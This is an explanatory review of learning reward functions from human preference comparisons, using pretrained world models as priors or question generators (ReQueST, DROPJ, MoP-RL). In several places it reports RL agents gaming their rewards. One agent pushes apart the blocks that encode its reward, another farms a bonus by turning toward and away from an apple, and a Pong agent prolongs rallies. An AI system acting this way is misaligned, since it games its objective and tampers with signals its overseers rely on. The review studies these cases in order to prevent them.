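# Using pretrained generative models as priors for learning reward functions from human preferences

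## Learning a reward from comparisons, and what a prior changes

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each step, and changes its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. In an Atari game, the score can serve as the reward. For tasks like clearing a table or scrambling an egg, nobody knows exactly what rule to write, and an agent trained on a poorly designed one often finds a way to score highly without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking.

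In preference-based reward learning, a person compares pairs of short clips of behaviour and picks the better one in each pair, and a program fits a reward function that agrees with those choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. The term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came later and now also covers other kinds of feedback. Each comparison takes a few seconds, but a task often needs hundreds or thousands of them.

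A generative model assigns probabilities to data or produces it, such as the next frame of a film, the next word of a text, or the next state of a robot arm. A model that predicts what an environment will do next is called a world model or dynamics model. It learns from unlabelled recordings, and once it predicts them well, it contains much information about which movements lead where and what ordinary behaviour looks like. Several reward-learning methods use such a pretrained model (one trained beforehand, usually on other data), either to rule out implausible reward functions or to find questions worth asking a person. Their designers often call the model a prior, the statistical term for what one believes before seeing the data. Whether the term fits depends on which part of the method uses the model.

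### The plain method

Most current systems descend from the design in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). That system recorded an agent's trajectories, meaning its sequences of observations and actions, and cut out segments of one to two seconds. A person watched clips of two segments and answered that one was better, that they were equally good, or that they couldn't be compared. The program discarded pairs the person couldn't compare.

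The reward model is a neural network that takes an observation and an action and returns a number. Write R(A) for the sum of these numbers over segment A. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons, turns two such sums into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

The probability depends only on the difference between the sums. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. Elo ratings in chess are used in much the same way to estimate the chance that one player beats another from the gap between their ratings.

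Training adjusts the network until the recorded answers come out as probable. Let y be 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B, and one half for a tie. The cross-entropy loss, summed over all pairs, is

L = −Σ [ y log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y) log P(B preferred to A) ]

A pair adds 0.13 to this loss if the predicted probability of the person's actual answer was 0.88, and 2.12 if it was 0.12, so confident mistakes dominate the training. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

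They also trained three networks instead of one, each on its own random resample of the answers. When the networks' predictions for a pair differ, the answers so far don't determine which option the person prefers. The program therefore drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and sent the person those on which the predictions varied most. This is a crude measure of uncertainty, and on some tasks choosing pairs this way did worse than choosing them at random.

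Three processes run at the same time. As the agent acts, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves its policy (its rule for choosing actions) against the predicted reward. The person compares pairs of fresh segments, and the networks are refit to the growing set of answers. Fresh segments matter because a reward model trained only on early behaviour has little data about what the agent will later do. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their answers at the start, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

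The method nearly matched training on the true reward in a set of simulated robot tasks, using 700 answers from people. On Atari games it used 5,500 answers, and the results were mixed. It also learned a backflip, which has no standard reward function, with 900 answers and less than an hour of the researchers' time.

The usual baseline today is *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which makes two main changes to this design. Before any questions, the agent explores with a bonus for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so that the first clips show more than random twitching. And whenever the reward model changes, the program recomputes the reward of all stored experience, so the agent can keep learning from old data. Given 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher, PEBBLE did as well as an agent trained on the true reward on three walking and running tasks. A reimplementation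 of the 2017 method, given up to 2,100 answers, did worse than the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Lee, Smith and Abbeel also taught a one-legged robot to backflip with 50 answers of their own, but the comparison with the earlier 900 is loose because nobody scored the flips. PEBBLE pretrains its policy, but no part of it predicts the environment, so it still counts as plain preference-based reward modelling.

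### Why a handful of answers settles so little

A comparison carries at most one bit of information, as Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. Ten perfectly reliable answers can therefore distinguish at most 1,024 candidate reward functions. If repeating a question would produce the same answer only 88% of the time, that answer carries less than half a bit. Yet even Zhou and Biyik's reward model, which is tiny by current standards, has more than 4,000 weights between its two hidden layers alone, and they fitted it with 60 answers.

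Comparisons also reveal little about individual steps. A person judges a whole segment, and the Bradley–Terry formula constrains only the segment's total reward. In a 50-step segment, a reward function could assign that total to the moment when the foot lands, spread it evenly over the stride, or tie it to a detail of posture that merely happens to accompany good walking. All of these reward functions fit the data, but they diverge when the agent starts to optimise, because it then visits states that the comparisons never covered. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) shows the same problem in language reward models, 25 of which performed almost identically on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data.

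Even unlimited answers can leave the reward partly undetermined, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). If people compare only complete trajectories from a starting state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every step changes none of their answers, because the additions cancel along each trajectory except for a constant shared by all of them. Here s and s′ are the states before and after the step, γ is the discount on future reward, and Φ is any function of the state that takes the same value at all starting states. The best policy doesn't change either, so this ambiguity is harmless. Comparing fragments of every possible length removes it, but practical methods compare segments of equal length, where a constant added to every step still cancels. For single outputs such as a chatbot's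 replies, the loss likewise fixes the reward only up to an additive constant (*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, 2026).

An odd corollary is that, with unlimited comparisons, noisy answers that follow the Bradley–Terry formula carry more information than perfect ones. Perfect answers reveal only the order of the options, while noisy answers also reveal how large each difference in reward is, because errors are more frequent when the options are close.

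These theorems concern the limit of infinite data, and Skalse and colleagues leave open how much a small data set determines about the reward. They observe that if an agent ends up in states very different from those in which it learned the reward, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias. This bias is a prior, even when it isn't stated explicitly.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

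Writing it down looks like this, with r for a candidate reward function:

p(r | comparisons) ∝ p(comparisons | r) p(r)

The left side is the posterior, which is how plausible r is given the answers. The first factor on the right is the likelihood, the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the answers received. The second, p(r), is the prior over reward functions. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, the cross-entropy loss plus −log p(r). So any penalty on the reward function that is added to the loss and doesn't depend on the answers acts as a prior. For example, Christiano and colleagues penalised large network weights, which is the same as assuming, before seeing any answers, that the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero.

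Suppose a robot carries a cup of coffee, and each question asks a person to choose between a slow, level carry and a fast, tilted one. There are three candidate rewards. The careful reward gives the level carry a total 2 points higher than the tilted one, so a person with that reward would pick the level carry with probability 0.88. The neutral reward gives both the same total, so the probability is 0.5. The hasty reward gives the level carry a total 2 points lower, so the probability is 0.12. The person picks the level carry every time. The table shows the posterior probability of the careful reward after each answer, with the remaining prior probability split equally between the other two rewards.

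| Prior on the careful reward | 1 answer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 1/3 (uniform) | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

The probability of the careful reward passes 80% after one answer if its prior is 0.6, three if the prior is uniform and six if its prior is 0.1. In the first case, multiplying each reward's prior by the likelihood of the answer gives 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.528 for careful, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for neutral and 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024 for hasty. These sum to 0.652, so the probability of careful is 0.528/0.652 = 0.81. Each further answer multiplies the odds of careful against neutral by 0.88/0.5 = 1.76, whatever the prior. Compared with the uniform prior, the good prior therefore saves two answers here and the bad one adds three.

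All three rows look more favorable than they usually would because they assume a run of identical answers. Even if the careful reward is the true one, six agreeing answers in a row occur less than half the time, and when it is compared with the neutral reward, one contrary answer cancels about two and a half agreeing ones. More generally, a reward function with a prior probability of zero also has a posterior probability of zero, whatever people answer. If two reward functions give the same probabilities to the answers to every question asked, the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays at its prior value.

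Many systems that do state a prior choose one that contains little information. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the prior treats every set of weights inside a ball of radius one as equally likely. Zhou and Biyik start from a normal distribution centred on zero in a 200-dimensional subspace of the network's weight space. Both are valid applications of Bayes' rule, but neither prior includes information about what people want.

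*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) builds an informative prior from demonstrations and a task description. A person first demonstrates a task to a robot arm, and the program infers which features the person attended to (distance to the laptop, say) and which they neglected (distance to a bystander). The prior over feature weights is a Gaussian in three blocks: it keeps the estimate from the demonstrations for the well-taught features, is flat on the neglected ones, and sits close to zero on features irrelevant to the task. A language model reads the task description and estimates how likely each feature is to be irrelevant, which sets how tightly the prior holds that weight to zero. In simulation this beat the standard approach, which takes the demonstrations at face value, by up to 30.8% when questions were few. The standard approach starts in the situation shown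 in the bottom row of the table and uses its early questions to get out of it. A user study also found better recovery of the reward. The system combines a pretrained generative model, a literal prior and human comparisons, but the model only estimates which features are irrelevant, and most of the prior comes from the demonstrations.

### Where a generative model can enter

A generative model rarely contributes directly to p(r) and is more often used in one of five other ways.

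A pretrained generative model can supply or select the questions. In ReQueST, for example, people judge behaviour generated by a world model. A question is useful when the remaining candidate rewards make confident but opposite predictions about the answer. Information gain measures this as the uncertainty about the answer under all the candidates together, minus the average uncertainty under each one alone. A pair scores zero if every candidate gives each option a 50% chance of being preferred. Zhou and Biyik tested information gain, ensemble disagreement and plain entropy with five learning methods, and only information gain did at least as well as random questions with all five. Better questions sharpen the likelihood but don't change p(r), so a model used this way is not a prior over rewards.

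A pretrained generative model can supply the features for the reward function. If the reward must be a weighted sum of quantities that the network computes, every reward function outside that family has a prior probability of zero. Putting a distribution over the weights, as Bayesian REX does, gives a prior in the strict sense. Without that distribution, the features still impose a hard restriction, and the learned reward can't represent what people care about if the features leave it out.

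A pretrained model can supply the reward model's starting weights. Training then begins from a network that has already learned to predict text or video, and with few human answers, the weights stay close to where they started. Nobody can write this prior down as a distribution, but its effect is visible. In *Helping or Herding?*, reward models from the same pretraining run agreed with one another on unfamiliar outputs much more than models from different runs did. They also overrated the same outputs. This is evidence that the starting weights influence the learned reward, but not that they improve it.

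A pretrained model can guide how credit is divided across time steps. Comparisons constrain only the total reward over a segment, so a world model's estimate of which steps mattered can determine how to split that total. This estimate usually enters as an extra term in the loss. If the term pulls the reward towards a pattern fixed in advance, it has exactly the form −log p(r) and can fairly be called a prior. If the target changes as the reward model trains, the term is still a useful regulariser, but it does not correspond to a fixed distribution.

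The generative model's likelihood can also be part of the reward, so that the agent gets more reward for behaviour the model assigns higher probability. The reward may also include a term learned from comparisons. Either way, the likelihood acts as a prior over behaviour. It becomes a prior over reward functions only if training uses it as the starting guess for the reward and penalises departures from that guess when fitting the comparisons.

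### What "sample efficiency" counts

Papers in this field use "sample efficiency" to mean different things. Label efficiency is how few human answers a method needs to reach a given performance. Interaction efficiency is how little the agent has to act in the real environment, which matters when a robot can break things. Pretraining tends to replace some of these answers and interactions with unlabelled data and computing time.

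Christiano and colleagues estimated the price of two of these in 2017. Training an Atari agent took about a day and $25 of computing, and 5,000 answers took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that further savings on labels already had diminishing returns. That conclusion holds when labour is cheap and anyone can judge the task, but not when the judge has to be a surgeon. It also leaves out the cost of pretraining, since their method had no large model to pretrain.

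A method that needs fewer comparisons does not necessarily need less interaction data, and vice versa. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) learns a world model from scratch alongside the reward and plans over imagined trajectories, seeking out those where the models are uncertain. It works within a fixed budget of comparisons, and its theoretical guarantee is stated in terms of episodes of interaction. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of comparisons, with 50 giving roughly the performance that otherwise takes 500 on three walking and running tasks, but its network also trains on every transition the agent has recorded. A pretrained world model may seem to need few comparisons and little interaction only because somebody else gathered the recordings it was trained on.

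Comparisons between methods also depend on what is measured, because a reward model that fits better does not necessarily produce a better policy. Zhou and Biyik's method predicted held-out answers at least as well as its rivals and trained about five times faster than an ensemble, but policies trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well across all the methods.

### Who answers the questions

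In most experiments, a simulated labeller compares the segments instead of a person. This is a program with access to a known reward function, which adds up the true reward of each segment and picks the segment with the larger total. It is free to use and answers immediately, and it lets researchers score the trained agent against the same reward that generated the answers. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, give cost as their reason for generating preferences this way. They ran every setting 16 times, which would have been too much labelling for human volunteers.

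Christiano and colleagues compared learning from human answers with learning from simulated ones. On the simulated robots, human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. They were better on one task, because the instructions asked people to favour a robot that stood upright. On Atari, human answers often worked about as well as 40% fewer simulated answers.

To make the simulation more realistic, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built imperfect labellers in *B-Pref*. One samples its answers from the Bradley–Terry formula, one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and one puts more weight on the end of the segment. Others skip pairs in which neither segment is good, or mark near-ties as equal. Skipping pairs and marking ties did no harm, and helped on a hard task. Wrong answers often hurt PEBBLE badly, which is a reason to discount label counts obtained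 with a flawless labeller.

Allowing for random errors in people's answers still leaves the assumption that they judge a segment by the reward it contains. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) challenges this with an example of two cars. One is speeding towards a wall but has not hit it when the clip ends, and the other scrapes the wall while escaping a crash. Summed reward favours the first car, because the crash lies outside the clip, but most people would favour the second. The paper proposes using regret instead, which measures how far each decision falls short of the best one available. In a grid-world driving task, regret predicted human preferences better than summed reward did. People can also be trained to judge by regret. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a regret-based learner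 more often recovered a near-optimal reward from the answers of subjects trained this way. Tests with a simulated labeller that sums rewards cannot reveal the problem, because its answers follow the formula that the reward model assumes.

Language models can also stand in for human judges, but no known reward function underlies their answers. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and synthetic preference data for training chatbots at equal cost. A few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic data gave high win rates. Human data matched it on helpfulness only at budgets about a hundred times larger, and did not match it on summarisation at any budget they tried.

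## ReQueST: asking people to judge imagined behaviour

With the plain method, people judge only what the agent has already done, so a robot has to drive into a ditch before anyone can label that behaviour as bad. Researchers call this the safe exploration problem. ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation", gets around it by asking people to judge hypothetical behaviour. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019; published at a conference in 2020), Reddy, Dragan and colleagues trained a world model on recordings, used it to generate trajectories, fitted a reward model to people's labels of those trajectories, and only then let an agent act.

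Invented situations also help when ordinary ones can't reveal what a person wants. Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a train from one group of people towards another. Suppose in the training environment either one track is always empty or the current track has fewer people than the other. A reward function that counts deaths and one that forbids diverting the train onto anybody then give the same answer in every case, so no number of labels can distinguish them. A case with five people ahead and one on the side track would distinguish them, but the agent might never encounter it.

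### From recordings to a reward model

ReQueST first collects recordings from the training environment, with no person involved. In the experiments an agent simply acted at random. A model then learns to assign each trajectory τ a likelihood:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · … · p(s_T | s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})

Here s and a are states and actions, p(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, and each later factor is the probability of the next state given the current state and action. The formula has no factor for the probability of the actions, so a trajectory in which a car swerves onto the grass can be as likely as one in which it stays on the road, as long as the grass appears where that steering would lead. The likelihood drops if the car jumps sideways or the road dissolves.

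For images, the method adds a variational autoencoder, in which one network (the encoder) compresses a frame into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and another rebuilds the frame from that code. In a car-racing game, the encoder turned each 64-by-64-pixel colour frame into 32 numbers. Searching over codes takes less computation than searching over pixels and tends to produce more realistic frames.

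The reward model is an ensemble of four small networks. Each classifies a transition (a state, an action and the next state) as good, unsafe or neutral. The program averages their probabilities and weights them by a fixed reward for each class:

R = P(good) · R_good + P(unsafe) · R_unsafe + P(neutral) · R_neutral

In a navigation task, the rewards were 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. A transition with a 5% probability of being good and a 15% probability of being unsafe therefore has an expected reward of 0.05 − 1.5 = −1.45, so even a modest probability of danger outweighs the reward for reaching the goal. For the racing game, Reddy and colleagues chose 10, −1 and 0 because they didn't want an overly conservative driver.

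The labels are categories for single transitions, not preference comparisons, and a simulated labeller supplied all of them. Reddy and colleagues say the method could in principle use comparisons instead, but they did not test this.

### Searching for a question worth asking

To make a question, the program looks for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

by gradient ascent on all the latent states and actions at once. J scores how useful a label would be. Ideally it would measure how much better the final agent performs once the reward model has learned from the label, but nobody can compute that for a realistic task. ReQueST uses four cheaper scores instead and runs a separate search for each.

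One score measures the networks' disagreement by averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each network's class probabilities and the ensemble's mean. For a single transition, this equals the information gain defined in the previous section, treating the four networks as equally plausible candidates. If two networks assign 90% to good and 10% to unsafe, and the other two assign the reverse, the score is 0.37.

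Another score is the predicted reward. Maximising it produces the behaviour an agent would pursue under the current reward model. If the person labels that behaviour neutral or unsafe, this reveals a case of reward hacking before any agent has carried it out. Minimising the predicted reward produces clips in which, for example, the car leaves the road as fast as it can. Ordinary recordings contain few such moments, so these clips balance the training data. The remaining score is novelty, measured as distance from every trajectory labelled so far. It helps most at the start, when the networks have been trained on too little data for their disagreements to be informative.

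The labeller classifies every transition in the four resulting trajectories, the networks train on the enlarged data set, and the loop repeats until the labeller, judging from the clips, is satisfied with the reward model. The agent then plans with the world model it already has, using model predictive control. At each step it searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward, takes the first action and plans again.

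### Realistic questions and informative ones

The constant λ sets how heavily the search penalises unlikely trajectories. With λ = 0.1, a trajectory ten times less likely than another must score 0.23 higher on J for the search to prefer it. For comparison, the disagreement among four networks is at most 1.39. With λ = 0, the search ignores likelihood and may return clips that nobody can interpret or situations that the agent will never meet. In the setting that Reddy and colleagues write as λ = ∞, the program searches only over the starting state and the actions, and the world model fills in the rest. The questions then look realistic, but they can only show places that the agent could reach from a plausible start.

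The term λ log p(τ) puts a prior on trajectories, not on rewards. In the image tasks, however, the generative model did restrict the reward, because the reward networks received its latent codes instead of pixels.

People also have to be able to answer the questions reliably. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) build this requirement into their model of the answers, so they need no separate penalty. They represent a person's taste as a point in a space of items and generate pairs for the person to compare, without using a world model. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula with constant noise, the search favours pairs that are far apart. But people hesitate over items that have nothing in common, as well as over items that are nearly identical. Nadagouda and colleagues therefore let the noise grow with each item's distance from the person's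 ideal point. The items in the best pair then lie on either side of the current estimate of that point, at a moderate distance, along the direction in which the estimate is most uncertain.

### Digits, a map and a racing game

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines that collected clips in the real training environment. One used an agent that pursued the current predicted reward, as in the design of Christiano and colleagues, and the other used an agent that acted at random. ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of these baselines. The generative model's contribution to this improvement differs greatly between the three tasks.

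| Task | Generative model | One question | λ used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST digits | autoencoder trained on all ten digits | a single image | 0.1 (uncertainty), 0.01 (novelty) |
| 2D navigation | none learned; a hand-written rule of motion | a single position on the map | 0 |
| Car Racing | autoencoder and recurrent network trained on recorded driving | a 50-step clip | ∞ |

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the task is to name them. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4, so the baselines never received a label for any digit in the test. ReQueST could generate those digits because its autoencoder had trained on all ten, as Reddy and colleagues disclose in a footnote. The experiment therefore shows how well ReQueST can learn from a few labels when unlabelled examples of the test cases are plentiful,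 but not whether a model can generate things absent from its data.

In the navigation task, a point moves around a square with a goal region at the lower left and a trap at the upper right. It starts training in the lower left corner, near the goal, and starts the test in the upper right corner, with the trap in its way. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and the final agent never entered the trap. The baselines learned about none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. In *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, Leike and Reddy (2019) plot the share of test runs in which the agent reached the goal without touching the trap, which fluctuated between roughly 0.6 and 0.8 for ReQueST and stayed at zero for both baselines.

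This is the most striking safety result in the paper, but it used a hand-written rule of motion rather than a learned generative model. With λ = 0 and questions one step long, the questions could be about any position on the map, even though the agent moves at most a hundredth of the map's width per step. The result shows the value of asking about places the agent hasn't been. The early questions also exposed a case of reward hacking. A few demonstrations had shown the goal up and to the right of the start, and the reward model extrapolated that going further in that direction was better still. As a result, the first high-reward questions were about positions in the far corner, which the labeller marked neutral.

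Only Car Racing tests the full method, with images, a learned world model and long clips. ReQueST's reward there peaked near 1,700 in Leike and Reddy's chart, while the baselines stayed under 1,000. The optimised clips were incomprehensible, even at high values of λ, until Reddy and colleagues started each clip from a real frame and confined each next state to a blend of the model's predictions.

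Another experiment tested a baseline that had the generative model but not the four scores, so it drew its questions from the model at random. Optimised questions led to faster learning than random ones on the digits and the map, and to a much better driver in Car Racing. So on the digits and the map, much of the gain over the original baselines probably came from access to states that the training environment didn't offer, and optimising the questions mainly reduced the number of labels needed. In Car Racing the optimisation was essential, because driving at random inside the model reveals little more than driving at random outside it.

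The best λ followed the same division. An intermediate value worked best on the digits, and λ = ∞ worked best in Car Racing, where training and test conditions matched and unrealistic clips were hard to label. For the map, Reddy and colleagues tried only the two extremes, on a task they had designed so that λ = 0 should do better. When they tested the digit and map reward models under the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes worse, so imagined questions help when the agent will face situations that its ordinary experience leaves out.

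The four scores also differed in usefulness. Leaving out the low-reward clips did the most harm in Car Racing, where unsafe moments are rare unless the program searches for them. On the digits, questions chosen for novelty helped early but hurt later, because they repeatedly showed a few similar-looking digits.

### Real people in a three-dimensional arena

An agent that explores at random to gather data for the world model can enter unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues suggested recording careful people instead, and Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) did so in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*. Their agent sees a simulated arena in first person. Two apples lie in the open, and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent "eats" an apple by walking up to it. In one version, the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off the edge. In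 the other, the distance between two red blocks encodes the agent's reward, and touching the blocks counts as unsafe because it tampers with the reward signal.

Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere and avoid the danger. They produced 15,000 recordings, about 10 million frames in total. A recurrent network then learned to predict future frames from past frames and a planned sequence of actions. Training took two weeks on eight graphics processors for each version and size of arena.

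The reward model needed only 10 person-hours. A contractor watched imagined 50-frame clips and drew a curve with the mouse to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. These reward sketches give far more information than a comparison because they assign a value to every frame. The first 500 sketches were for clips of random actions. Rahtz and colleagues then generated 200 more clips by searching for the highest and lowest predicted reward, without the uncertainty and novelty scores. They searched only over actions and the world model generated the frames, which corresponds to λ = ∞.

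For comparison, they trained a standard reinforcement learning agent on the true reward. It learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it first fell off the edge more than 900 times. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, all of them mistakes contractors made while recording. Its agent ate about two of the three apples, compared with one for an agent moving at random. In the version with the blocks, the standard agent pushed the blocks apart to set its reward permanently high and collected hardly any apples, while ReQueST's agent could still do the task.

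Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written bonus to the learned reward. The contractors had sketched higher values the closer the agent was to an apple, so an agent maximising those values would walk up to an apple and stand there. The reward model also couldn't detect that an apple had just disappeared, because it saw only one frame at a time. The bonus gave the agent 100 points whenever the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it would if a nearby apple vanished. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by approaching an apple, turning sharply away and then turning back to do it again.

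The agent did worse with simpler labels. It ate barely one apple when contractors marked moments as good, unsafe or neutral, as in the original ReQueST. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had few good moments to learn from. The sketches avoided this problem because every approach to an apple gave the model some information.

Rahtz and colleagues also tested the effect of using less data. The agent's performance stopped improving after roughly 250 sketches. The world model's prediction error kept falling smoothly with more recordings, but even with 100,000 of them, apples still appeared and disappeared in its predictions, which they attribute to the network's design. They measured only prediction error in that test, so it doesn't show how many of the 160 hours the agent needed. The count of unsafe events also leaves out the agents they ran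 in the "real" arena to choose the reward model's training settings. They acknowledge that nobody could choose settings this way where accidents matter.

### Whether a world model can show failure

In another test, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained an unsafe event, retrained the world model and collected new sketches. The agent was about as safe as before. This is the strongest evidence that people can teach an agent about danger without anyone getting hurt. But the contractors had walked near the edge and had marked the approach to it as bad. Some accidents have no gradual approach, and Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. They suggest practising with plastic cups in the hope that the world model generalises.

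Recent tests of larger world models give reason for doubt. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave robot world models released by others action sequences that fail when carried out. On one set of simulated tasks, one of these models predicted a success value above 0.5 for 79% of the failures, and it ranked successes above failures no better than chance. Models that predict video showed the same tendency, producing clips of failing actions that looked like successes. An honest labeller would mark such a clip as good, and the reward model would learn the wrong lesson.

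Adding more demonstrations of success did not help. Xu and colleagues instead altered successful action sequences, for example by loosening the grip, ran them to see which ones failed, and trained the model on the results. The share of failures rated as successes fell to 30%, and to between 30% and 43% across four separate training runs. This worked much better than adding the same number of failures from the robot's ordinary attempts, probably because each altered sequence shows how a different action changes the outcome from the same starting point. The drawback for safe exploration is that somebody has to carry out the failures in a simulator or on a real robot.

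Imagined unsafe behaviour can match what a real robot does. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind edited hazards into images of a robot's workspace and used a video model to predict what the robot would do. When told to quickly grab a red block, the imagined robot touched a person's hand. The researchers rebuilt such scenes with real props and saw the unsafe behaviours that the model had predicted. However, they were testing a finished robot policy and did not train a reward model on the clips. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) considers this use of video models underexplored and warns that their predictions are least dependable for rare, dangerous events outside the training data. *RENEW* (2026) instead uses people's preferences to repair the world model itself.

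### Comparisons with reasons

ReQueST and its 3D successor both use a generative model trained beforehand, but neither uses comparisons or has a literal prior over rewards. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) presents DROPJ, which asks real people for comparisons and a reason for each one. MoP-RL had already used comparisons in simulation. DROPJ has no prior over rewards either.

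DROPJ gets its clips by letting a person play inside the world model with the arrow keys, not by searching for informative trajectories. The player is encouraged to crash on purpose. In Car Racing, ten imagined games of 30 seconds each were enough. DROPJ then draws random pairs of 20-step segments from these games for the person to compare.

For each pair of clips, the person says whether each one is safe. If only one is safe, the program records a full preference for it, with a label of 1 in the cross-entropy loss. If both are safe, the person picks the better one, but the label is only 0.75. Two unsafe clips count as a tie. With a label of 0.75, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also 0.75, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.1. With a label of 1, the loss keeps falling however large the difference gets. The safety judgements therefore give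 the reward model information about how large the difference should be, which a preference alone would not.

Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that such labels make a reward model prioritise safety. The proof shows only that safety answers affect the network's training more strongly while its predictions are still uncertain, and twice as strongly at a predicted probability of 0.5. Experiments are needed to show whether the agent then drives more safely.

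In the experiments, with 500 comparisons, the car trained on preferences with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences alone, and it visibly slowed down for bends. But it covered less of the track than the car trained on preferences with ties allowed. Asking for reasons added less than a second to each answer, which took about eight seconds in total.

Collecting clips from played games mainly saves time compared with ReQueST. On the researchers' computers, ReQueST took more than three minutes to optimise each 50-step clip, so the person would have waited about four hours for the 75 clips used to train its best model. Playing ten games took five minutes. To test the effect of the played clips alone, Kazantzidis and colleagues labelled them the way ReQueST does. The driver trained this way scored higher on average than ReQueST's, but the difference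 was only weakly significant (p = 0.06), and it strayed onto the grass about as often. Switching the labels to comparisons with reasons clearly improved both measures.

These results depend on very few people. A second labeller repeated the comparisons, and the resulting car never touched the grass and scored about 2,090. A standard agent trained on the true reward reached about 2,800, after about 50,000 steps on the grass. The two labellers almost never disagreed about pairs involving danger, though they both skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, often because the world model had produced nonsense or the case was debatable. Random answers to 60% of the pairs without danger did little harm, but the method failed once more than 15% of the answers about danger were wrong.

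DROPJ needs recordings that contain failures. The researchers made 600 by playing the real game, sometimes driving badly on purpose, so the claim of zero unsafe steps in training applies only to the agent. When the world model was trained on 25 recordings, it could barely draw a bend, yet the car drove almost as well and as safely as before. With 10 recordings, the car could hardly drive at all.

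A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars, and took 1,500 comparisons. Each kind of danger had its own label strength, so the researchers could choose which accidents the car should try hardest to avoid. But lowering the label for collisions with other cars from 1 to 0.98 also made the car hit more potholes, because a collision often pushed it into one.

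## MoP-RL and Sim-OPRL: comparing pairs of imagined trajectories

An agent that plans with a world model imagines many trajectories before each action and discards almost all of them. In MoP-RL (model-based preference-based reinforcement learning), a person compares pairs of some of these discarded trajectories, whereas ReQueST needs a label for every transition. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) developed MoP-RL in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* with assistive robots in mind, because a robot that helps people at home has to learn how each of them wants a task done. MoP-RL also plans with the reward model while that model is still being trained, so the pairs people compare change as the agent's behaviour improves.

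### Plans as comparison pairs

MoP-RL starts by training a dynamics model on recorded transitions. The model predicts how the state will change from the current state and action, and is trained to minimise squared error. For tasks observed as images, the dynamics model is a video-prediction network. In the simplest task, the recordings come from an agent acting at random. In the other tasks, random actions don't explore far enough, so Liu and colleagues trained an agent to seek novelty. The agent's bonus is the error of a network trained to predict the output of another, randomly initialised network, which is large in states unlike those visited before.

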